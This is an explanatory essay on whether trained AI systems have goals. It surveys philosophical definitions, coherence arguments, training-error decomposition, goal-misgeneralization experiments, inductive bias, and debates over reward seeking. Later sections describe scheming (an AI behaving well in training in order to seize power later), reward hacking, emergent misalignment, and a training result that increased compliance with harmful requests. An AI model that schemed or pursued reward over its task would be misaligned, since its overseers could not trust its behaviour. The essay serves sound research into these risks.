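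It is harder to tell which goal a feedback system has. If a lamp beside the thermostat warms its sensor, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. One could say that the thermostat is failing to keep the room warm, or that it is succeeding in keeping its sensor warm. The question is harder still when the thing a system aims at does not exist. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) mentions a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The salmon seems to be heading for that stream, but it can't receive any signals from a stream that no longer exists.

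### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that one can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), from what its parts are designed to do (the design stance), or by supposing that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move (the intentional stance). Someone who can't follow the program can still predict that the computer will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behaviour from the intentional stance, and he allowed that even a thermostat has them in a minimal sense.

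Saying that the ball "wants to be low" doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict just as easily with elementary mechanics. The liver is easier to understand as an organ with certain functions.

This makes having a goal seem to depend on the observer's ignorance. Filan objects that a definition of this kind breaks down once you have a program's source code and can work out its behaviour mechanically. Dennett answered similar objections by imagining Martians who can predict, from physics alone, every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. The Martians miss a real pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the market would have responded in the same way. The pattern is there whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. But Dennett's answer doesn't give Filan what he wanted,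 a way to find the pattern by reading the code.

### Function as a history of selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea for biology, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. A diseased heart that can no longer pump therefore still has the function of pumping.

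A thing's function, in this sense, is a fact about how it came to exist. Under Wright's formula, the bottle cap has the function of keeping the water in, and the liver has several functions, none of which is to earn money. Having a function does not imply that either of them optimises anything. As Okasha remarks, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

The goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Wright's example is freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a function can be something that merely goes along with the goal. Doormats went along with front doors in a similar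 way in the delivery robot example.

Because selected functions depend on history, an exact copy of a liver that formed by chance would have none. This seems odd to many people, since the copy would keep a patient alive just as well. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, prefer an account based on how the organism works now. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body needs this to keep going and in turn keeps the heart going. The choice of account also matters for trained networks. If a second network got the same parameters by chance, it would behave identically but have no training history, so on the selection account only the trained network could have functions.

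### Target states and basins of attraction

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) proposes that an optimising system is one that tends to move towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same targets if something disturbs it on the way. This definition distinguishes an ordinary bottle cap, which stays on its bottle only while nobody twists it, from the superintelligent cap that one commenter on Filan's essay imagined, which had arms and a small factory and was determined to stay on.

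Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from a guess of 1 with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it, and the final answer is the same. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash after such a change. Flint puts every number that the computer can represent in the basin, but some of them don't lead to the square root of two. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, from 0 it stops at once because the slope there is zero, and from 100 its next guess is about −3,899 and later guesses grow without limit. This error affects the example but not the definition, and Flint himself says that every basin has an edge.

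The ball in the valley is an optimising system by this definition, but a weak one. It will still reach the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but it will not get past a barrier, and it will stay where it is if someone turns it into a cube. A system made up of the ball and a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom can cope with barriers too. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, because a nudge to one changes where they all end up. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. The bottle and cap fail because the water only stays where it already was, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

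Besides this robustness, Flint describes two other ways in which optimising systems differ. Some divide clearly into a part that optimises and a part that it works on, such as a robot and the vase it is carrying, while a growing tree has no such division. Some are also easy to redirect: a tiny change to the robot's memory can send the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change to a valley will make the ball settle on a ridge.

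Flint argues that it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that does the optimising. The optimising system is a person earning money together with the economy around them, and the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking which part optimises is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This answer is reasonable for livers, but less satisfying for someone who is about to connect a program to the internet and wants to know whether the program is the part that will resist intervention.

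In machine learning, the definition distinguishes the system that trains a network from the trained network itself, and people often confuse the two. A computer training a network by gradient descent is an optimising system, because it recovers if somebody disturbs the parameters. Flint says that a trained network that identifies faces in a single pass is not one. A trained network could still be part of a new optimising system, such as a coding agent that keeps editing until its tests pass and repairs any file that someone breaks in the meantime.

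The definition has two further difficulties. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that "smaller" is unclear when there are infinitely many configurations. For example, there are as many numbers between 1.41 and 1.42 as there are positive numbers. Measuring the sets by length would help here, but in general somebody has to choose the measure. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions count any simple system with an attractor as optimising, whereas people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

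The table applies the four accounts to the test cases.

| | Negative feedback | Intentional stance | Selected function | Basin of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | No gain over mechanics | None | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes | Barely | Keeps the room at a set temperature | Yes |
| Bottle cap | No | No | Keeps the water in | No |
| Liver | Yes, for blood sugar | Little gain over knowing its jobs | Processes nutrients and poisons, among others | Only as part of a larger system |
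| Animal | Yes, in much of its behaviour | Yes | A separate function for each trait | Yes, while it lives |

### Any behaviour maximises something

Economists and AI researchers often use a fifth test, which is whether a system's behaviour maximises some utility function. Without further restrictions, every system passes it, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Let a history be the full record of what a system observes and does, h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T), where each o is an observation and each a an action. A policy π picks an action for every possible record so far. Choose any policy you like and define

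u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π always produces a history with a utility of 1, whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because u is never more than 1, so π maximises expected utility. The same argument works if π sometimes chooses at random, provided u is 1 for every history in which π had some chance of picking each action taken.

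We can write down u only if we already know everything the system would do, so we can't use it to predict anything new. The same is true of the reward of +1 and −1 that makes any single policy optimal.

If we restrict the utility function, some behaviour fails the test. Suppose that utility may depend only on which fruit a man ends up with and how much money he has left, and that more money is always better. A man who pays for three swaps and ends up with the apple he started with has not maximised any utility function of that kind. But the restriction is hard to justify. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests, in effect, asking whether maximising utility is the best compact explanation of what the system does. It is not the best compact explanation for a creature that twitches at random, because the utility function would have to list every twitch.

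### Must capable agents maximise utility?

If the test is empty, that matters a good deal for a well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. The argument starts from what decision theorists call coherence. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple, each by enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with the apple, she pays a penny to swap it for chocolate, another to swap the chocolate for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. She ends up with the apple she started with and three pence less, so she would have done better to keep it.

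1. An agent that does not maximise the expected value of some utility function will sometimes follow dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies, because it or its makers would notice the waste and put a stop to it.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility is goal-directed: it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.
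5. A very capable goal-directed agent is dangerous if its goals differ from ours.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The triviality result shows that a creature twitching on the ground also maximises a utility function, and nobody would call it goal-directed. Coherence alone doesn't show that someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has wasted money, since they may have wanted a weekend there. So we cannot conclude from the coherence theorems alone that a capable AI will gather resources or resist interference; we also need some reason to think that it cares about outcomes.

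Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but argues that it settles less than people think. She argues that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and that a system can look coherent from outside while being incoherent inside. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence highest, but if the program in fact contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then both it and its makers have a reason to change it.

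Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happily passing the time, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument is over. Grace expects that removing such conflicts will usually make a system more goal-directed, because a system that no longer works against itself has more effect. For example, a creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value one particular sequence of trades. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure towards coherence is, and observes that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

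Grace's reply seems right, but it applies to systems that already contain something like preferences, and she allows that the arguments may not apply to a creature without them. So one can't use it to show that a trained network has goals in the first place. It does support the claim that if training gives a network conflicting goals, and the conflict lowers its reward or costs its users money, further training will tend to reduce the conflict.

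In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument's first step. He argues that the theorems people cite don't prove what it needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that an agent whose preferences break their conditions will follow dominated strategies. That claim needs a separate argument for each condition, and Thornley thinks the argument fails for completeness, the condition that an agent has a view on every pair of options.

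Suppose a woman is offered a job in Leeds and has no view on whether it is better or worse than one in Cardiff. She prefers the Leeds job to the same job on £1,000 less, but has no view on how the lower-paid version compares with Cardiff either. She might give up Leeds for Cardiff, and then Cardiff for the lower-paid job in Leeds. This is a dominated strategy, because it leaves her £1,000 worse off than if she had kept the first offer. Thornley argues that she can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down the better-paid Leeds job, this rule makes her refuse the lower-paid one, and she can follow it without forming a view on whether Leeds or Cardiff is better.

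Once she has moved to Cardiff, she behaves exactly as if she preferred it to the lower-paid job, but this depends on what she happened to turn down earlier. If she had started in Cardiff, she could have taken the lower-paid job without breaking the rule. So her choices over time don't fill in the missing preferences. Some utility function over whole histories does fit her choices, but such a function can be found for anyone's choices.

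Together, Shah's and Thornley's objections weaken the argument under either definition of utility. If utility may depend on the entire history, every agent maximises it and nothing follows about goals. If utility may depend only on outcomes such as jobs and money, maximising it is a substantial claim, but avoiding dominated strategies isn't enough to establish it. The conclusion could still be true, since engineers train many systems by scoring the outcomes they produce. This is a much more direct reason to expect the systems to pursue outcomes than any theorem about preferences.

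### Behaviour or mechanism?

Biologists were arguing about whether goals are real long before anyone asked the question about neural networks. Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if a program, mainly in the organism's genes, guides it to an end point. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, focused on behaviour and held that a goal-directed system must be able to reach its goal by different routes and adjust internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. He added a further condition to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

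Okasha thinks that both men were too quick to assume that biologists already know which processes are goal-directed, and that these processes form a natural kind. The usual list includes a tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon swimming home and a person writing an article, and explaining how one of these works does not help us explain the others. Perhaps all they have in common is that they remind us of somebody trying to do something. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people see purposes where there are none.

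Okasha doubts that behaviour can show whether a system is pursuing a particular goal, because the same behaviour is compatible with many goals. Mayr's idea of a genetic program doesn't fit what biologists now know about genes, whose effects depend on their surroundings and aren't fixed in advance. Okasha thinks the best remaining account is that the system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Some animals do have such states, but it is doubtful that a tadpole growing into a frog does, since its genes would have to represent the shape of a frog.

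Some claims about goals in nature are probably literally true and others are not. Scrub jays delay hiding their food if another bird is watching, and the researchers who studied them argue that only beliefs and desires can explain this. *Portia* spiders scan the ground and then take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, and that this rule is enough to produce the detour, even though it looks planned.

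Biologists make a different sort of claim when they say that an organism is trying to maximise its fitness, roughly the number of its surviving descendants. Okasha considers this a metaphor that is useful as long as all the organism's traits serve that end. They usually do, but in one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The genes spread even though the male produces far less sperm, so their effect can't be explained as something the fly is trying to achieve. Even when selection has produced an organism, then, one cannot assume that everything it does serves a single objective.

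People who study AI are divided in a similar way. Those who follow Dennett hold that two systems with the same behaviour are equally goal-directed, whatever is inside them. Filan holds that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", although he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has produced the mechanistic definition he asked for. The disagreement has few practical consequences if "behaviour" includes everything a system would do in every possible situation, but engineers only see a system in a limited number of tests. A program that searches for a way to reach a goal may pass the same tests as one that follows a fixed rule, then act very differently in a new situation. So even someone interested only in behaviour seems to have a good reason to care about mechanism.

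Experimenters can make progress without a full definition. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for rats that have learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat, then gives it the lever again. A rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the food. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests for AI systems that also rely on intervention, to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from systems that only appear to have one. An engineer could begin such a test on the delivery robot by moving the doormat. If the robot follows the mat wherever she puts it, the mat affects its behaviour, but a fixed rule could produce the same result. If she then found the score that the route planner gives to mats, changed it to favour dustbins,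 and saw the robot work out new routes to dustbins on streets it had never seen, she would have good evidence that the robot contains a goal and uses it to choose where to go.

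## Whether training produces a system that meets its objective

The first claim of the objective-function picture is that a trained system meets its training objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it is false in all realistic conditions. In their view, much ordinary talk in the field relies on it, including Sutton and Barto's description of an agent's goal.

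### Three ways to fall short

Let L(f) be the risk of a program f, which is its average loss in use. Let f* be the best program of any kind, including programs that the engineer's formula cannot express, and let f̂ be the program that training produces. The assumption is that L(f̂) = L(f*).

Two more programs help to explain why this fails. Let f₁ be the best program that the engineer's formula can express, and f₂ the one with the lowest loss on her training examples. Then

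L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₁) − L(f*)]

because the terms in the middle cancel. The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because the search stops before it reaches the lowest point. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the examples are only a sample of the world. The third is the approximation error, which arises because the formula is too rigid.

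The line example shows all three. Suppose that when the system is used, x is 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and y is always x + 1. The engineer has only the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), has chosen the form y = θx, and stops gradient descent after two steps, at θ = 1.2.

| Program | Rule | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Best of any kind (f*) | x + 1 | 0 |
| Best line through the origin (f₁) | 1.43x | 0.143 |
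| Best line for the two training points (f₂) | 1.6x | 0.280 |
| Where the search stopped (f̂) | 1.2x | 0.387 |

The approximation error is 0.143, the estimation error 0.137 and the optimisation error 0.107.

The optimisation error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be. If the engineer had stopped after three steps, at θ = 1.4, her average loss in use would have been 0.147, compared with 0.280 if she had finished the search, so the optimisation error would have been −0.133. Her two training points make the slope too high, and stopping early happens to correct for that. Engineers often stop training early for this reason. The assumption still fails, because 0.147 is more than zero.

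The assumption is therefore false, but few practitioners hold it in this strict form. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million violates it, and hardly anyone would mind. Engineers set aside test data because they expect mistakes, and the split into three errors is standard in statistical learning theory.

Falling short of an objective is also different from having another one. A chess program that sometimes misses the best move is still playing to win, and the program that returns 1.2x has no goal. Maier and colleagues mention that some writers call the whole shortfall "inner misalignment". Hubinger and colleagues used that idea more narrowly, for a system with a represented objective that differs from the training objective. A shortfall alone is not enough to support Maier and colleagues' further argument, which runs from Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops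 being a good measure) to loss of control.

The part of the argument about estimation error survives. As Maier and colleagues point out, a rigid formula or an unfinished search leaves the objective unchanged, while training on a limited sample changes the objective itself. For the engineer's two points, 1.6 is in fact the best slope. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a system as learning from a loss function and a data distribution together. The delivery robot's training objective therefore combined the points for stopping at the door with a simulator in which every door had a mat. A low average loss on that simulator gives no information about the robot's performance at bare doorsteps, because they contributed nothing to the average.

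### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes how two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, so the training score does not distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this problem for goals. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, the two goals have exactly the same best policies. The paper's lemma is that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, but the paper doesn't give the probability of this happening.

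The standard example is CoinRun, a game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles between them that kill on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earn the same reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with a coin at the end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. New agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels did this far less often, and moving the coin in more levels reduced the behaviour further.

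An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the raw scores in this experiment are easy to misread. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. *CoinRun* reports that the trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and suggests that its slightly higher score may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

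The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. On all 114 occasions when the agent reached the wall, it continued through, which fits "go right" better. The training method also used a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides changes to the policy. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. One training run with one reward seemed to have produced two networks that replaced the coin with different things, moving right for the policy and the wall for the critic. This makes it harder to infer a system's goal from its reward.

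In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

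It can be hard to tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or is just incompetent. To distinguish the two, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores its agents on the suspected unintended goal, which plays no part in their training. An agent that scores badly on the intended goal but well on the unintended one is still competent.

*Goal Misgeneralization* collected further cases in 2022, some of them outside reinforcement learning:

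- An agent that collected apples among monsters trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps it went on gathering shields after the monsters were gone.
- Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the worst possible order, the agent followed the bot and did much worse than chance, although its own falling score was among its inputs.
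- The language model Gopher saw ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. Given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was.

The researchers say they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the list gives little idea of how common it is. They are also unsure about their most practical case, in which OpenAI's InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. The people who rated its answers in training may have preferred helpful answers even when the questions were harmful. If so, the model had learned what its training rewarded.

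### The same problem in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report the closest counterpart of CoinRun in a language model. They turned school maths problems into 1,266 four-option multiple-choice questions and trained small open models by rewarding them for choosing the right answer. The right answer was always option A for one group of models, while its position varied for a control group. Every reward was correct, but in the first group, solving the problem and always choosing A led to the same reward.

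On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% after the control training and 31% after the training in which A was always right. It chose A 26% of the time after the control training and 94% after the other. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 67% to 26%, about what guessing would give, and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models mostly went on solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is bigger than some of the Qwen models that went on solving them.

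Many of the affected models could still do the maths. For one of them, Qwen2.5 3B, another language model judged that 66% of responses contained reasoning that supported the right answer but then gave the wrong letter, compared with 6% after control training. A cruder check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, put the figure at 19%, compared with 0% after control training.

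The habit also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A on 72–80% of 50 questions from subjects such as biology and logic, compared with 24–32% for the control. On one question with a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B. After 200 more training steps on shuffled questions, the models from two of the three training runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

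This is good evidence of underdetermination but weaker evidence about goals, because "choose A" is a fixed response that needs no planning, whereas the CoinRun agent had to find a new route through every level. The order of training may also have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the answer before the reasoning. A small model that cannot do the sum without writing it out can learn little from such a stage except that A is right.

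Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a more extreme case. They first trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on transcripts of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next, the researchers rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A only. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

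The model could still produce the answers, but training had made it respond as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. The experiment shows that more training on a correct reward can make a system worse at the same task under a different label, though the researchers don't claim that natural failures look like this.

Some failures occur without anyone arranging them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found unintended patterns in a range of leading commercial and open models. In one, a model contradicts true statements. Its post-training data included examples of rejecting false statements, and the model had learned to reject more than it should. Removing those examples reduced the problem, as did adding examples in which the model accepts true statements.

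### What breaks the tie

If two policies earn the same reward, other factors must determine which one training finds. Researchers call these factors inductive bias. They include the network's architecture, its starting parameters, the order of the data and how the training algorithm updates the parameters.

A small version of the delivery robot shows how this works. Suppose its planner scores a place using two adjustable weights, a for mats and b for doors, and that a mat fills three times as much of the camera image as a door. The score is then 3a if there is only a mat, b if there is only a door, and 3a + b if there are both. In training, every right place has both and should score 1, so the loss is

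(3a + b − 1)²

The loss is zero for a program that responds only to doors (a = 0, b = 1), for one that responds only to mats (a = ⅓, b = 0), and for every mixture in between. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent changes a three times as much as b at every step, because the mat is more prominent, and it ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The trained program outputs 0.9 for a mat without a door and 0.1 for a door without a mat.

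The order of training also matters. If the robot had practised on bare doors first, b would have reached 1 before any mat appeared, and a would have stayed at 0 because there was no error left to correct. Including a bare door in even one example in fifty also removes the tie, because only a = 0 and b = 1 gives zero loss on every example. Gradient descent takes longer to reach those values when such examples are rare. Something similar may explain why moving the coin in 2% of levels made so much difference.

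Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found both effects in real agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent with two objects at once, in 276 pairings. Agents usually preferred the shape they had trained on to the colour. A preference from the first stage often outlasted the second. When both training objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent learned much less about the second object's new feature, as the robot does when b is already 1. Reversing the two stages could therefore leave an agent with quite different preferences.

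Networks do not in general prefer shape to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, matching the colour, in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. Whether a network follows shape or colour seems to depend on the particular objects and network.

A more general tendency is simplicity bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-ins that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that come up more often. "Go right" is simpler than "find the coin" for a network that sees only pixels, because the network can follow it without recognising coins. But what counts as simple depends on the network, and a person would probably call both rules simple.

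In a language model, much of the bias comes from what the model already does before reward training begins. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an idealised model that follows policy i with probability wᵢ. Let rᵢ be that policy's average reward and r̄ the average over the whole mixture. Each policy has an adjustable score, from which the model computes the probabilities, and gradient ascent raises the score at the rate

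wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while the remaining 0.6 goes to policies that earn nothing. Then r̄ is 0.4, and the two scores rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06. The more probable policy's lead grows, even though both policies earn the same reward. In this model the policies themselves never change, which is a strong simplification.

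Other work on language models gives mixed evidence about how much a model's training history matters. Much of it studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that an earlier round of training can make the effects of a later round spread more widely, even when the two rounds teach different behaviour. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.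 In some cases, training may nearly always reach the same kind of solution even though many solutions are possible in principle.

### Can one count the possibilities?

Some people try to estimate the danger without knowing the biases. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of their reasoning, which is that one should expect an X if the space one draws from contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y. Maier and colleagues reason this way when they say that vastly more programs fit the training data than are correct on every input.

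The best-known dispute is over scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In a report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument that training seems more likely to produce a schemer than an AI that behaves well without such a plan. The reasoning is that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a limited range would lead it to behave well without scheming.

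Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that machine learning cannot work. If a network learns to answer yes-or-no questions and 1,000 of them are held back as a test, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer the test questions, all compatible with perfect answers in training. Nearly all of them get about half the test right. If each were equally likely, no network would do noticeably better than a coin toss on new questions, yet networks routinely do. They argue that the mistake is to assume that all the possibilities are equally likely when nobody has shown that training makes them so. They also doubt that an AI has inner goals, separate from its behaviour, that could be counted.

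Critics answered that memorising the training data was a real problem, and that networks avoid it today because engineers worked out how to prevent it. Nobody has a comparable record of preventing scheming. A looser version of the argument doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. Its claim is only that so many goals would lead to scheming that we need a positive reason to expect training to avoid them all.

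Belrose and Pope seem right about the strict version. The count also depends on whether one counts behaviours or settings of a network's parameters. Many different settings can produce the same simple behaviour, so simple behaviours may be common among possible settings even if they are rare among possible behaviours. But their comparison with test questions is limited, because those questions come from the same source as the training data. A good record on them doesn't show what a system will do in a changed environment, such as one where somebody has moved the coin.

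The CoinRun result doesn't clearly favour either side. Countless policies fit the training levels, including bizarre ones, and the agent learned one of the two or three that a person would have thought of. This suggests that inductive bias rules out most of the policies that fit, but the policy the agent learned was still not the one intended.

The alternative to counting is to measure the biases, but researchers have not got very far with this. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three language models, in about 240 runs, and recorded how the other traits changed. On average, an untargeted trait moved about a quarter as much as the targeted one. The best predictor of the side effects of training on written examples was the result of the same training on a different model (a rank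 correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect ordering). Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached only about 0.35. Switching to training on reward changed the pattern of side effects, even for the same trait in the same model. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be noise. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which was one of the larger effects and the opposite of what the correlations between traits in people would predict.

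## Whether a system trained on reward comes to want reward

A game-playing agent like the one in CoinRun has no information about how engineers train it. A language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own begins, and it can infer that something is probably scoring its answers. Many people expect such a system to end up wanting the score for its own sake. Whether it would depends partly on what a reward does to a policy.

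### One policy-gradient step

Suppose a policy has two actions, A and B, and keeps an adjustable score for each. It turns the scores into probabilities with the rule

probability of A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy happens to take A and earns a reward of 1. The simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, now changes each score by

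learning rate × reward × slope of the log-probability of the action taken

The slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's score rises by 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05, which raises the probability of A to about 0.525. A reward of 0 would have left the probability unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475.

The number 1 is never an input to the policy. The training program multiplies by it once and does not use it again. After many such steps, the policy takes A nearly every time and gets close to the highest reward possible, although nothing in the policy represents reward.

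In a larger network, the same rule adjusts every parameter that helped to produce the action. Suppose the delivery robot's score for stopping is a·m + b·n, where m is 1 if it has recognised a front door and n is 1 if it has predicted that stopping will earn points. Both are otherwise 0. The weights a and b start at 0, and the score for driving on is fixed at 0. If the robot stops and earns a reward of 1, the rule raises a by 0.05·m and b by 0.05·n. If the robot had recognised the door but made no prediction about points, a is now 0.05 and b is still 0. If it had done both, both weights are now 0.05. Much of the dispute about whether AI will want reward is about how often systems make this kind of prediction during training.

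### Turner's argument

Alex Turner wrote a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and believed, as he says many of its authorities do, that trained agents try to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, explains why he changed his mind. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. His example is a cleaning robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would press the button itself and leave the rubbish where it was. Turner expects that the robot won't do this, for roughly these reasons:

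1. Reward affects a policy only by changing its parameters.
2. The change mostly strengthens the processing that led to the rewarded action.
3. While the robot is learning, that processing concerns rubbish, bins and its own arm. It doesn't concern the button.
4. Training therefore builds up habits and goals to do with rubbish.
5. By the time the robot understands the button, it already cares about tidying. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and tidy less, so it leaves the button alone.

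Turner revised the second premise a few months later. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he decided that this isn't true in general and now says only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This somewhat weakens the argument, because gradient descent changes whatever parameters most easily make the action more likely, and these may belong to a computation that the network was barely using.

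One objection is that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward, such as reaching red things in the mazes where every door was red. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want many other things more. He also asks why anyone would expect the robot to form thoughts about reward rather than about the blue walls of the room where it trained. This comparison seems unfair. The walls are blue whatever the robot does, so thinking about them can't help it choose, whereas an accurate prediction of reward helps it choose in every room and on every task.

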